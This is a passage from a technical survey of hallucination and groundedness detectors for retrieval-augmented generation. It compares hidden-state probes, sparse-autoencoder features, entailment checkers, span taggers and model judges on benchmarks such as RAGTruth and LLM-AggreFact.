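A linear probe on Llama-2-7B has 4,096 inputs. A linear classifier with *d* inputs can perfectly separate up to *d* + 1 examples, whatever their labels, unless the examples are affinely dependent (for example, if three lie on one line). RAGTruth has 2,965 answers from Llama-2-7B, so a probe that reads one state per answer could classify all of them correctly even if the labels were random.

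In *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations*, Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) trained five probes on 10,500 answers that Llama-2-7B gave to questions from SQuAD v2. The simplest probe averages the states over all layers and tokens and passes the result to a small neural network. Its AUROC was 0.953 on the training pool but 0.744 on 5,000 new answers. A more elaborate probe uses attention to combine first the tokens and then the layers. Its AUROC fell only from 0.895 to 0.858, so a larger classifier does not always overfit more.

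Researchers limit memorisation by penalising large weights, giving the probe fewer inputs, or stopping training when the score on held-out answers stops improving. They also need to keep all the tokens of an answer on the same side of the split, because dividing them can inflate the scores, as it did for Lookback Lens.

### What a successful probe shows about the model

If a probe works on new answers, the hidden states contain information that correlates with the labels. The model may not use this information when it writes, and the information may not be about groundedness, since the probe may instead be detecting the type of task or the length of the answer.

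A probe can also work on a model that did not write the answer. CH-Wang and colleagues ran Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-70B on answers written by Llama-2-13B, and probes on the three models showed no statistically significant difference. At least part of the signal is therefore available from any similar model given the source and the answer, and need not come from the generator detecting its own mistake.

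*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge, not whether its statement is true. If so, a probe could miss an answer that the model confidently recalls from memory but that contradicts the passage.

### SAPLMA: true and false statements without a source

Probes of this kind were first used to detect whether statements are true. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) argue that a model needs some representation of truth to predict what comes next. For example, a text that says the sun orbits the Earth is likely to go on to call this an old misconception.

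The dataset for the SAPLMA detector contains 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, including cities, animals and chemical elements. Most of the false ones were made by swapping in a value from another row of a table, as in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". SAPLMA reads the hidden state at the end of a statement and classifies it using a neural network with three hidden layers, which can learn patterns that a linear probe can't.

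Azaria and Mitchell trained SAPLMA on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so it could not succeed by learning facts about one subject. Averaged over the topics, it was right 71% of the time with OPT-6.7B and 83% with Llama-2-7B, compared with about 50% for guessing. Accuracy with Llama-2-7B ranged from 69% on chemical elements to 92% on cities.

They also tested for memorisation by shuffling the labels. With OPT-6.7B, training accuracy was 86.4% on the real labels and 62.5% on the shuffled ones, and they concluded that the classifier lacked the capacity to overfit completely. But the network has about 1.1 million weights and was trained on roughly 5,000 statements, so a likelier limit is that it passed through the data only five times. Its 62.5% accuracy on the shuffled labels also shows that it memorised to some extent.

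SAPLMA was less accurate on 245 statements that OPT-6.7B wrote itself. The best layer reached 64%, or 71% after Azaria and Mitchell used some of the statements to choose a better cut-off. The best layer also changed, from the 20th to the 28th.

None of these statements comes with a source, so a probe trained on them can only check a statement against what the model learned in training. If the model had learned that the bridge opened in 1996, the probe might classify "1996" as true even when the passage gives 1998. Azaria and Mitchell distinguish the problem they study from errors relative to a given input.

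### Probes for text generated from a source

CH-Wang and colleagues trained probes directly on groundedness labels. Llama-2-13B wrote 4,684 news summaries, 924 conversational replies based on one sentence of knowledge, and 4,998 restaurant descriptions based on a list of attributes. Three annotators marked the smallest spans that would have to change for the text to be grounded, and a token counted as ungrounded if at least two annotators marked it. Of the responses, 28% of the summaries, 70% of the conversational replies and 54% of the restaurant descriptions were ungrounded.

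Their best probe averages the states so far using learned weights and combines the predictions from all 80 positions. The table gives F1 for whole responses. The first row is a baseline that flags responses at random, at the rate that gives the best F1 on validation data.

| Detector | News summaries | Dialogue | Restaurants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random flags | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Probability of the response | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
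| ChatGPT, prompted | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Expert annotator | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Probe | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.90 |

The probe beat every text-only method tested, including the entailment checker SummaC, which scored 0.68 on summaries. Those methods were weak by current standards. On spans, with partial credit for overlap, the probe scored 0.55, 0.81 and 0.56, while the expert scored 0.40, 0.84 and 0.56.

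The probe may have beaten the expert on whole responses because it learned the original annotators' habits from thousands of their decisions, better than a person could, rather than because it understands the sources better. The expert, a separate annotator who had studied the training labels, and the probe both had to reproduce the majority view of the three original annotators. Those three agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.39 for summaries, 0.50 for dialogue and 0.55 for restaurants.

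### Natural errors and edited errors

Natural errors are expensive to label, so CH-Wang and colleagues also tested whether probes could learn from artificial ones. For summaries they used an existing dataset in which people had edited correct summaries to introduce mistakes. For the other two tasks they left the response alone and changed the source so that it no longer supported the response. These are the F1 scores for whole responses:

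| Training errors | Test errors | News summaries | Dialogue | Restaurants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | Natural | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Edited | Natural | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Natural | Edited | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Edited | Edited | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

Probes detect edited errors best when trained on them, but this training transfers poorly to natural errors. On restaurant descriptions, the probe trained on edited errors scored 0.71, the same as random flagging. On dialogue, it scored only 0.04 better than random.

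The F1 of 0.17 is the most extreme result. About half of the edited test summaries contain an error, so an F1 this low means the probe caught fewer than a fifth of those. Part of the reason may be that different people labelled the two sets under different instructions. Llama-2-13B also did not write the edited summaries, and its hidden states on a human sentence with one altered fact may be quite different from its states when it makes its own errors.

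### RAGLens: sparse features in place of raw states

Xiong, He and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders*, introduced RAGLens, which translates hidden states into another form before classifying them. The individual numbers in a hidden state rarely have a clear meaning, because models represent many concepts as overlapping combinations of them. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites the state as a much longer list of features, most of them zero:

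features = the largest entries of (encoder matrix × state + constants), with the rest set to zero

rebuilt state = decoder matrix × features + constants

Training adjusts both matrices so the rebuilt state is close to the original. Because only a few features can be active at once, each tends to represent one recognisable pattern. The autoencoder for Llama-2-7B turns 4,096 numbers into 131,072 features, of which 192 are active at each token. Its training uses general text and needs no groundedness labels.

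To reduce 131,072 features per token to one verdict per answer, RAGLens first takes each feature's highest value anywhere in the answer, because averaging would dilute a brief signal. Xiong and colleagues prove that, for features that fire rarely and independently, the information this maximum carries grows with the length of the answer and with the square of the difference in firing rates between the two classes. Long answers may also have higher maxima simply because they give each feature more chances to fire.

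Next, RAGLens keeps the 1,000 features with the highest mutual information with the label, those that most reduce uncertainty about whether the answer is ungrounded. Suppose 50 of 100 answers are ungrounded, so the uncertainty is 1 bit per answer. If a feature fires in 40 of the ungrounded answers and 10 of the grounded ones, knowing whether it fired reduces the uncertainty to 0.72 bits, so its mutual information is 0.28 bits. A feature that fires in 25 answers of each kind has zero mutual information with the label.

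The last step is a generalized additive model:

log-odds of being ungrounded = constant + *f*₁(feature 1) + *f*₂(feature 2) + … + *f*₁₀₀₀(feature 1,000)

Each *f* is a curve learned from the data, so a feature's effect can be nonlinear, unlike in logistic regression. Because the effects add up, an analyst can see how much each feature contributed to a prediction.

### Results for RAGLens

Xiong and colleagues report these AUROC values on answers by two Llama-2 models:

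| Detector | RAGTruth: 7B | RAGTruth: 13B | Dolly (AC): 7B | Dolly (AC): 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | 0.711 | 0.803 | 0.650 | 0.709 |
| ITI | 0.671 | 0.850 | 0.549 | 0.653 |
| ReDeEP | 0.746 | 0.824 | 0.795 | 0.842 |
| RAGLens | 0.841 | 0.896 | 0.876 | 0.857 |

RAGLens leads ReDeEP by 0.07 to 0.10 on RAGTruth, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The Dolly (AC) results are harder to interpret. Xiong and colleagues selected features on one half of the data and tested on the other, and each half contains only about 50 answers. RAGLens estimates mutual information by sorting a feature's values into 50 bins. With one answer per bin, any feature whose values all differ would look perfectly informative.

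RAGLens also works within single tasks, where ReDeEP often fails. The next table gives AUROC for versions of RAGLens that Xiong and colleagues trained and tested on the same RAGTruth task, using Llama-2-7B's hidden states.

| Version | News summaries | Question answering | Yelp descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token, selected features, additive model | 0.751 | 0.810 | 0.830 |
| Maximum, all features, logistic regression | 0.731 | 0.834 | 0.840 |
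| Maximum, selected features, logistic regression | 0.766 | 0.847 | 0.801 |
| Maximum, selected features, additive model (RAGLens) | 0.819 | 0.884 | 0.845 |

These tests probably include answers from all six RAGTruth generators. Training and testing on all of RAGTruth gives an AUROC of 0.881 in the same experiment, but only 0.841 in the comparison that uses only Llama-2-7B's answers. Pooling generators can raise AUROC, but the scores within each task are still far above those of ReDeEP's token version.

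The sparse features seem to add little accuracy. Xiong and colleagues gave the same selection step and additive model the raw hidden states, and the results were about equally good when they kept many dimensions. The sparse features did better only when the classifier was limited to a few inputs. In a test on Llama-3.2-1B, feature values also worked better before the step that sets most of them to zero than after it. RAGLens's advantage over SAPLMA therefore probably comes more from reading the whole answer and from the classifier than from sparsity.

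Sparse features do make the detector easier to inspect. One feature in Llama-3.1-8B activates on phrases such as "at the age of" when the source gives no age. Another responds to unsupported numbers. Xiong and colleagues tested it on a summary that said eligibility for a medal ran from January 1, 2021, although the source article gave no year. The feature was highly active on the date. Its activity fell when they added "2021" to the article, but stayed high when they added "2023". This is good evidence that the feature depends on whether the answer agrees with the source, not just on the answer's wording, but it comes from only a few hand-picked cases.

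They also changed the "at the age of" feature while the model was writing. With the feature set to zero, the model invented an age of 25. With it set to a high value, the model wrote "an unspecified age". Amplifying a feature that predicts errors can thus make the model more careful, which fits Xiong and colleagues' suggestion that the feature represents a risk of error. The result also shows why a feature's correlation with errors isn't enough to tell whether it causes them.

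### RAGognizer: train the detector and the model together

RAGLens and SAPLMA leave the language model unchanged. Ridder, Lessel and Schilling (2026), in *RAGognizer*, train the model and its detector at the same time, so that the model's states become easier to classify. The detector is a small neural network that reads each token's state at the middle layer. Training minimises the sum of two losses:

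total loss = next-word loss + λ × detection loss

The next-word loss is the usual one for language models, and the detection loss penalises wrong predictions about which tokens are ungrounded. Ridder and colleagues set λ to 1. Training changes only the detector and a set of LoRA adapters, small matrices added to the model's layers.

The training data follow HalluRAG's design, with half of the prompts unanswerable. They differ in using facts newer than 23 May 2024 and unhelpful passages that resemble the relevant one. Four models wrote 18,492 answers, 40% of them for training, and Gemini 2.5 Flash marked the ungrounded tokens. One person checked 100 answers, and Gemini's labels for whole answers had an F1 of 95.4% when compared with that person's labels.

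Joint training made the two classes easier to separate. With Llama-2-7B, the AUROC for ungrounded tokens at the middle layer rose from 0.789 to 0.896. It also changed what the models wrote:

| Share of answers | Llama-2-7B: original | With detector | Text training only | Qwen3-4B: original | With detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ungrounded, all questions | 57.0% | 13.3% | 43.8% | 5.6% | 3.6% |
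| Ungrounded, answerable | 43.0% | 15.5% | 60.9% | 8.3% | 5.5% |
| Ungrounded, unanswerable | 70.9% | 11.1% | 26.8% | 2.9% | 1.7% |
| Refusals | 23.0% | 45.2% | 66.6% | 45.2% | 46.8% |

Llama-2-7B improved greatly. Much of the improvement came from learning to decline the half of the questions that can't be answered from the passages, but errors on answerable questions also fell by almost two-thirds. Qwen3-4B, a newer model, already declined most unanswerable questions, so it had much less room to improve.

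It is less certain that the detection loss caused the improvement. The "text training only" model learned from reference answers, while the token labels belong to model-generated answers, so the two runs seem to differ in training text as well as detection loss. A run on the same generated answers with λ set to 0 would separate the two effects.

As a detector, RAGognizer with Qwen3-4B reached a token AUROC of 0.933 on its own dataset and 0.903 on RAGTruth's question answering task, which it was not trained on. Lookback Lens, trained on RAGTruth, scored 0.854 on the same task. Ungrounded tokens are rare in that task, so AUROC overstates how well both detectors perform. Training for detection alone gave slightly better results on RAGognizer's own data (0.937 against 0.927 in that comparison), but the resulting model can no longer write answers.

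### Token probes for long answers

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) built probes that flag invented names, dates and citations as a model writes. Their prompts ask for long factual answers and supply no documents. Claude Sonnet 4 labeled each entity by searching the web, so the labels record factuality. Obeso and colleagues contrast this with CH-Wang and colleagues' work on supplied sources. On Llama-3.3-70B, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.87 and a probe with LoRA adapters had 0.90, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy.

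The loss Obeso and colleagues use to train their probe would be just as useful for groundedness. A labelled span is often longer than the actual error. In "born in 2002", only the last digits may be wrong, but the ordinary loss penalises the probe for every token in the span that it doesn't flag. They gradually replace this loss with one that depends only on the highest score in the span. If three tokens score 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, the ordinary loss averages 1.57, while the new loss is −ln 0.9, or 0.11. For a correct span, the new loss is low only if every token scores low.

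Ridder and colleagues tested a version of this probe on data with supplied sources. Its token-level AUROC was 0.701 on RAGTruth's question answering and 0.700 on their own dataset, well below RAGognizer's 0.903 and 0.933. They also used a dataset in which some contexts agree with common knowledge and others contradict it. For whole answers, the probe of Obeso and colleagues scored 0.974 when the context agreed with common knowledge and 0.851 when it didn't, whereas RAGognizer scored 0.961 and 0.938. The output of a probe trained on factuality thus seems to depend partly on the model's existing knowledge, which is a problem when a system has to follow its documents.

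### How many labels a probe needs

The most serious objection to probes is that they need labels. *FaithLens* (2025) notes that annotation is costly and that annotators often disagree. Scores such as LUMINA's need far fewer labels, or none.

There is little direct evidence on how many labels are enough, but a single task may need only a modest number. In one experiment, CH-Wang and colleagues trained each probe on a random subset of their data, using the same number of responses for every probe. They don't give the number, but it can't be much above 650, because the dialogue training set contains no more than that. With these subsets, F1 was 0.70 for summaries, 0.93 for dialogue and 0.86 for restaurants, compared with 0.75, 0.94 and 0.90 with all the data. For summaries and restaurants, the probes therefore reached most of their full-data F1 with a fifth of the labels or less.

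Language models can also supply the labels. Salehmohamed and colleagues used Mistral-7B, with no human labels, to judge whether the passage supported each answer, and their best probe reached an AUROC of 0.858. But Mistral-7B also labelled the test answers, so this score measures how well the probe predicts Mistral's labels, including the wrong ones. Wrong labels can be common. When Obeso and colleagues inserted known errors into correct text, their labelling system caught 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities.

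A probe learns its annotators' conventions along with any more general signal, and more labels from the same annotators only reinforce those conventions. In the dialogue data of CH-Wang and colleagues, "yea it is pretty hard" is ungrounded if it is the entire reply but acceptable next to a grounded fact. In their restaurant data, "high prices" is an error if the source says "more than £30". RAGTruth has its own rule for empty fields in the Yelp data. Probes trained on HalluRAG lose accuracy on other data, although the change of subject and prompt may explain as much of the loss as the change of convention.

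## Fifth approach: check the answer against its source by reading the text alone

The people who labelled RAGTruth compared each answer with its source, without access to attention weights or hidden states, and researchers score every detector on that dataset against their labels. This is the strongest argument for checkers that read only text. Whether a passage supports a sentence depends on the two texts, not on how a model produced the sentence. The bridge passage doesn't mention fees, so "free of charge" is ungrounded whether the words came from an FFN, an unlucky sample or a human editor.

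A text-only checker also works on closed models, whose internals outsiders can't examine, and a developer can keep the same checker after replacing the generator. It is still unclear how accurately such checkers can tell whether a source supports an answer.

### Entailment checkers: AlignScore and HHEM

An entailment checker takes a source and a claim and returns a score for how well the source supports the claim. AlignScore, from 2023, is a 355-million-parameter model trained on 4.7 million pairs of texts from tasks such as question answering and paraphrase detection. Wang, Kulkarni and Qi (2024), in *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency*, describe how it scores an answer:

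1. Split the source into chunks of about 350 tokens, and the answer into sentences.
2. Score every sentence against every chunk.
3. Keep each sentence's highest score.
4. Average these scores over the answer.

The bridge passage fits into one chunk. Suppose "The bridge opened in May 1998" scores 0.98 and "Pedestrians and cyclists can use it free of charge" scores 0.30. The average is 0.64, so the answer would pass a cut-off of 0.5 despite its ungrounded sentence. Applying the cut-off to each sentence separately would flag the second one.

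Small changes in how a name or number is written can mislead AlignScore. When Wang and colleagues changed "2,000 ft" to "2000 ft" in a correct claim, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.02. When they misspelled the name Marie Louise as "Mari Louze", the score stayed at 0.97. They then cleaned the training data, added examples with altered names and numbers, and trained a different base model on about a tenth as many examples. This raised the mean AUROC over four benchmarks from 0.796 to 0.831.

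Vectara's HHEM also returns a score between 0 and 1. In an example from Vectara's *HHEM 2.1*, a summary names a director for the film *Boyhood*, but the source describes the film without naming one. The original HHEM scored the summary at 0.98, and version 2.1 scored it at 0.26. The open version of HHEM 2.1 has only 110 million parameters. PromptLayer's catalogue entry for it, *hallucination_evaluation_model*, lists a balanced accuracy of 74.3% on RAGTruth's question answering and 64.4% on its news summaries. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of supported claims that a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects, so guessing scores 50%.

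### MiniCheck: train on documents with a sentence missing

Errors written on request often have a recognisable style. *MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) partly avoids this problem by changing the document instead of the claim.

Suppose the claim is "Cyclists can use the Kestrel Bridge free of charge." GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only together, such as "The council owns the Kestrel Bridge" and "Cyclists pay nothing on council bridges." It then writes a document containing both, which is the supported example. It creates an unsupported example by writing another document from the same material without one of the two sentences, and a further check confirms that the claim no longer follows. The same claim appears with two similar documents and opposite labels, so a model can't predict the label from the claim's wording alone.

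The second method starts from real documents, with GPT-4 summarizing part of a document in one sentence. The researchers then delete the sentences of that part one at a time and check which facts in the summary still follow. Together, the two methods produced 14,000 examples. The researchers added 21,000 from ANLI, an existing entailment dataset, and fine-tuned Flan-T5, a model with 770 million parameters, on all of them.

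The MiniCheck paper introduces LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark built from ten datasets with human labels. Most of its claims are sentences that models wrote without any errors being deliberately inserted. MiniCheck's average balanced accuracy on the benchmark was 74.7%, compared with 70.4% for AlignScore and 75.3% for GPT-4. Running the whole benchmark cost $0.24 with MiniCheck and $107 with GPT-4.

Many earlier checkers split each sentence into smaller claims. The second bridge sentence would become "Pedestrians can use the bridge", "Cyclists can use the bridge" and "Using the bridge is free", and only the last would fail. Tang and colleagues found that splitting hardly affected accuracy. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 75.3% to 75.6% and AlignScore's from 70.4% to 71.5%, while MiniCheck's fell from 74.7% to 73.3%. Splitting also made checking two to four times as expensive. Splitting still helps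 to locate an error, because MiniCheck gives only one score per sentence.

Replacing words such as "it" with what they refer to did not help on this benchmark either. The researchers still expect this step to matter when a system has to search for evidence for each sentence.

### Span taggers: LettuceDetect and its successor for code

A span tagger marks the faulty words directly. *LettuceDetect* (Kovács and Recski, 2025), which was trained on RAGTruth, reads the context, question and answer together and gives every answer token a probability of being ungrounded. It then joins neighbouring tokens above 0.5 into spans. In the bridge answer, it should give high probabilities to "free", "of" and "charge" and return them as one span. The larger version has 396 million parameters, and the two versions process about 30 to 60 answers per second on one graphics card.

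In *Beyond Document Grounding*, Kovács, He and colleagues (2026) extend span tagging to answers about source code, developer tool output, and structured documents. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B, a small language model, to quote each unsupported string and name its type. For the bridge sentence, it would ideally return "free of charge" as an unsupported addition. Software then finds the quoted string in the answer.

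A language model creates training data by proposing small replacements in a correct answer, and software applies them and records their exact positions. One edit inserts a call to `set_active_device`, a function that doesn't exist, and only that name is labeled as an error. The detector trained on this data had a span F1 of 60.2% on code, 71.9% on tool output and 81.7% on Wikipedia pages. It scored 57.4% on RAGTruth, the test set with natural errors. Much of the gap may arise because the other three test sets, which are new, contain the same kind of artificial edits as the training data.

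Other checkers did badly on code. The best prompted model, with 550 billion parameters, had a span F1 of 21.6%. A 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck caught every faulty answer, but only half of the answers it flagged were faulty. About half of the test answers contain an error, so it did no better than a rule that flags everything. Kovács and colleagues found that such checkers often flag correct new code. A patch adds lines that are not in the source, so a checker has to determine whether they follow from the developer's request and the existing code.

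### RAG-HAT: a fine-tuned detector that explains its verdicts

In *RAG-HAT*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on RAGTruth in two stages. They first trained the model to label each sentence, then trained a separate set of adapters to explain the label. For the bridge answer, the detector would label the second sentence ungrounded and explain that the passage doesn't mention fees. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the explanations used for training. If its own label for a sentence differed from the human label, the researchers had it try again.

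A model that only predicted labels had a higher sentence-level F1 (73.6%) than one that wrote the description and the label together (65.8%).

The next table compares the F1 scores of text-only detectors on RAGTruth. The scores are percentages for whole answers, except in the last column, which is for spans.

| Detector | Question answering | Yelp descriptions | News summaries | All answers | Spans |
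|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, prompt of Niu and colleagues | 45.6 | 78.3 | 47.6 | 63.4 | 28.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, prompt of Song and colleagues | 57.6 | 86.2 | 71.4 | 76.7 | – |
| LettuceDetect, large | 70.2 | 88.5 | 59.7 | 79.2 | 58.9 |
| Qwen3.5-2B tagger | – | – | – | 81.8 | 57.4 |
| RAG-HAT | 74.8 | 91.6 | 67.6 | 83.9 | – |

The last three detectors trained on RAGTruth, so they could learn its conventions, such as the rule about empty Yelp fields. GPT-4 Turbo had no such training, yet with the better prompt it scored highest on news summaries.

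### Model judges

A model judge is a general language model prompted to check an answer against its source. For example, a developer can give it the bridge passage and the sentence about pedestrians and cyclists, and ask whether the passage supports every part of the sentence. The model outputs yes or no, sometimes after writing out its reasoning. The developer can also take a vote among several models.

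LLM-AggreFact shows progress best because its maintainers keep a public leaderboard. They have since added RAGTruth as an eleventh dataset, so the 2024 results on ten datasets are not exactly comparable with the others. *HalluGuard* (2025) lists the scores for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Bespoke Labs' *Bespoke MiniCheck* gives the score for the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck. The 2026 results come from *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026).

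| Checker | Kind | Datasets | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | Entailment checker | 10 | 70.4% |
| MiniCheck, 770 million parameters | Entailment checker | 10 | 74.7% |
| GPT-4 | Model judge | 10 | 75.3% |
| GPT-4o | Model judge | 11 | 75.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Model judge | 11 | 77.2% |
| MiniCheck, 7 billion parameters | Entailment checker | 11 | 77.4% |
| nimble-v4-max (2026) | Decision model | 11 | 79.5% |
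| GauntletScore (2026) | Three models combined | 11 | 79.5% |
| Unnamed frontier model (2026) | Model judge | 11, sample | 79.6% |

Decision models, a new type of model, answer closed questions with probabilities instead of generating text. They held the top five places on the leaderboard in November 2026.

GauntletScore, from the company Genstrata, splits a claim into parts and asks two decision models about them. It also consults a general frontier model unless both decision models are confident that the source supports the claim. A contradiction counts only if two of the three models agree on it. The combination beat the two decision models by 1.7 and 2.2 points. It beat the frontier model by only 0.4 points (80.0% to 79.6%) on a sample of 2,992 claims, which could be due to chance. Combining the models mainly changed the balance of errors. GauntletScore accepted 2.7 points more of the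 supported claims than the frontier model did, but caught 2.0 points fewer of the unsupported ones.

### Wrong labels limit the scores

In 2024, the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck had the best score on LLM-AggreFact's eleven datasets, 77.4%. The best score has risen by only about two points since then, although language models have improved greatly. Faulty labels are probably part of the reason. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) examined 1,749 examples from 14 datasets, including all eleven in LLM-AggreFact, and judged 6.7% to be mislabelled and 9.1% to be ambiguous.

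Correcting the first group and removing the second changed how the nine checkers ranked on macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from 76.0% to 86.0% and OpenAI's o1 from 72.7% to 85.4%. The 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck rose only from 73.4% to 81.2% and fell from second place to fifth. This procedure may favour model judges, however, because people reviewed only cases where at least one of four language models disagreed with the original label. Errors that all four models shared with the annotators would have gone unnoticed.

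Some datasets changed far more than others. In the ExpertQA sample, the number of unsupported claims fell from 50 to 29. All the leading systems of 2026 score between 59% and 61% on ExpertQA, about the same as GPT-4 in 2024, so the dataset's labels may leave little room for improvement. In the sample from AggreFact-CNN, a set of news summaries, the number fell from 47 to 21. GauntletScore has its largest lead on AggreFact-CNN, scoring 76.5% against 70.1% for the next best system. Hobbs and Hinson chose GauntletScore's rules using the benchmark's development data, so some of that lead may come from matching doubtful labels.

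### Paraphrases, long sources and scattered evidence

Rathmayr and colleagues argue that text-only detectors rely on surface evidence and can miss a fluent paraphrase of something the source never said. For example, a checker might accept "The crossing costs nothing on foot or by bike" because it fits the subject of the bridge passage so well. On RAGTruth, they measured an AUROC of only 0.663 for the smaller MiniCheck and 0.661 for a prompted 3-billion-parameter model.

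Tang and colleagues built MiniCheck's paired documents to make a checker sensitive to such small differences in support. The low score may also reflect how the test used MiniCheck, which is designed to check single sentences but apparently received whole answers. LLM-AggreFact splits RAGTruth's answers into sentences, and nimble-v4-max reaches 90.5% balanced accuracy on them. Small checkers can clearly miss unsupported content, but the low score is weak evidence that reading the text can't reveal it.

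When a source is long, a checker may have to cut off the text, and one that works in chunks may separate facts that belong together. LettuceDetect accepts up to 4,096 tokens. RAGTruth hardly tests this limit, since its examples average about 800 tokens and none exceeds 2,632. Newer models accept longer inputs, such as 32,768 tokens for the Qwen3.5-2B tagger, but this doesn't ensure accurate checking. On AggreFact-CNN's full-length articles, the six single models with the highest overall averages score between 63.9% and 67.8%, though the dataset's doubtful labels make these figures hard to interpret. Hobbs and Hinson address the difficulty of long sources by checking each part of a claim separately.

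Evidence can also be spread over several passages. Suppose one passage says that the council owns the Kestrel Bridge and another says that all council bridges are free to use. Together they support "free of charge", but neither does so alone. MiniCheck scores a claim against each document separately and keeps the highest score, so it could wrongly reject this claim. Tang and colleagues say that a developer can join the documents into one input, although they didn't need to do so for any of their datasets.

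Joining the documents helps only if the checker can combine the facts. Seo and colleagues found that the larger MiniCheck did much worse than the best model judge on two datasets that require several steps of reasoning. Training a small checker on artificial examples of such reasoning significantly improved it on these datasets without making it worse on the others.

### Sensitivity to prompts and model updates

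The two GPT-4 Turbo rows in the RAGTruth table show how much a judge's results can vary. GPT-4 Turbo had a precision of 46.9% and a recall of 97.9% with the prompt of Niu and colleagues, but 70.3% and 84.4% in the test by Song and colleagues. The prompt differed between the tests, and the model may have changed too. When Vectara repeated published tests of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 with the same prompt template, the precision and recall values nearly swapped. Vectara suspects that OpenAI's updates to the models caused this.

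Judges also differ in how readily they give a firm verdict. *DeepSciVerify* (2026) had models check 565 scientific claims against the abstracts of cited papers. GPT-5.4 tended to label the evidence insufficient, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to choose "supports" or "contradicts". The older GPT-4 was the most balanced. Changing the judge can therefore change the number of flagged answers even if overall accuracy stays the same.

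Seo and colleagues recommend adding worked examples to the prompt, because a short instruction can't cover all the borderline cases. Nine examples improved 11 of the 12 language models they tested, and o1 with examples was the best checker overall. Vectara, which sells a checker, instead recommends a dedicated classifier. A developer can keep using the same version of the classifier, so its scores don't change without warning.

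### Cost per answer

LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* warns that verifying an answer with GPT-4 can easily cost over ten times as much as generating it, because the model must run many times. Tang and colleagues give the example of biographies of 110 to 150 words, each with 26 to 41 separate facts. Comparing every fact with five documents takes 130 to 205 checks per biography.

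The usual way to reduce the time and price of checking is to use a small checker. Vectara reports that HHEM 2.1 takes 0.6 seconds for a 4,096-token context on a consumer graphics card, compared with up to 35 seconds for RAGAS using GPT-4. Another option is to call an expensive judge only for difficult claims. In GauntletScore, the two cheaper models settled 20% of the claims and judged 98.7% of those correctly. The saving was modest because the frontier model still had to read the other 80%. Hobbs and Hinson also describe RAIM, a panel of ten small open models whose balanced accuracy was about 2.9 points below that of a frontier judge, for roughly 1/64 of the price.

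## Do the scores measure what they are said to measure?

Names such as "parametric knowledge score" imply that the number measures how much the model recalled. This is a theory of how the model writes, which a text-only checker doesn't need. Sun and colleagues believe that too little copying and too much recall cause ungrounded text, and that their scores track this mechanism. Later researchers have adopted this reading. *InterpDetect*, for example, defines the external context score as the extent to which a model draws on its context. The opposing view is that the scores only correlate with error and also vary with uncertainty, the type of task or the position of a word in the answer.

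A score that only correlates with unfaithfulness can still be a useful detector, but it may stop working when conditions change. For example, if a score detects errors mainly because it rises late in an answer, where errors tend to occur, it will fail on answers whose errors come early.

### ReDeEP's interventions

Sun and colleagues tested their account by interfering with Llama-2-7B while it processed grounded answers from RAGTruth. In one experiment, they replaced the attention scores of the 32 top-ranked copying heads with random numbers. In another, they multiplied by ten the output of the five late FFNs most closely related to errors. As controls, they did the same to other heads in the same layers and to FFNs in adjacent layers.

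Sun and colleagues then measured the change in the model's loss, which is higher when the model gives the actual next token a lower probability. For example, if that token is "1998" and noise cuts its probability from 0.8 to 0.2, the loss rises from −ln 0.8, or 0.22, to −ln 0.2, or 1.61. Interfering with the chosen heads and FFNs affected the loss significantly more than interfering with the controls. The researchers concluded that these components have a causal relationship with ungrounded text.

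The experiment shows that the chosen components affect how well the model predicts grounded text, but the loss doesn't show where the lost probability goes. When the probability of "1998" falls from 0.8 to 0.2, the other 0.6 could go to "1996", as the theory predicts, or to unrelated words because the model no longer works properly. Random attention also cuts a head off from the question and the answer so far, as well as the passage. Multiplying an FFN's output by ten does more damage if the output was already large, so the chosen FFNs may simply have larger outputs than their neighbours.

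A more basic limitation is that this test used only grounded answers, so it can't show whether weak copying or strong recall caused the errors in ungrounded ones. Sun and colleagues also cite more direct evidence, their attempt to reduce errors by reweighting the same components, which a later section covers.

Sun and colleagues' other main finding is that the model mostly loses information after attending to it. They suggest that some heads may suppress what the copying heads retrieve, but they did not test this. The most-attended chunk was relevant in 77.5% of cases, but this figure needs a baseline. If a source has three chunks and two are relevant to the error, a random choice would be right 67% of the time.

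### Heads that change roles

ReDeEP's scores are based on the assumption that models use the passage through attention and their memory through FFNs. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) examined models whose context contradicts what they learned in training. It found that some attention heads in the middle and later layers promote the answer in the context while others promote the memorised one, so recall also passes through attention.

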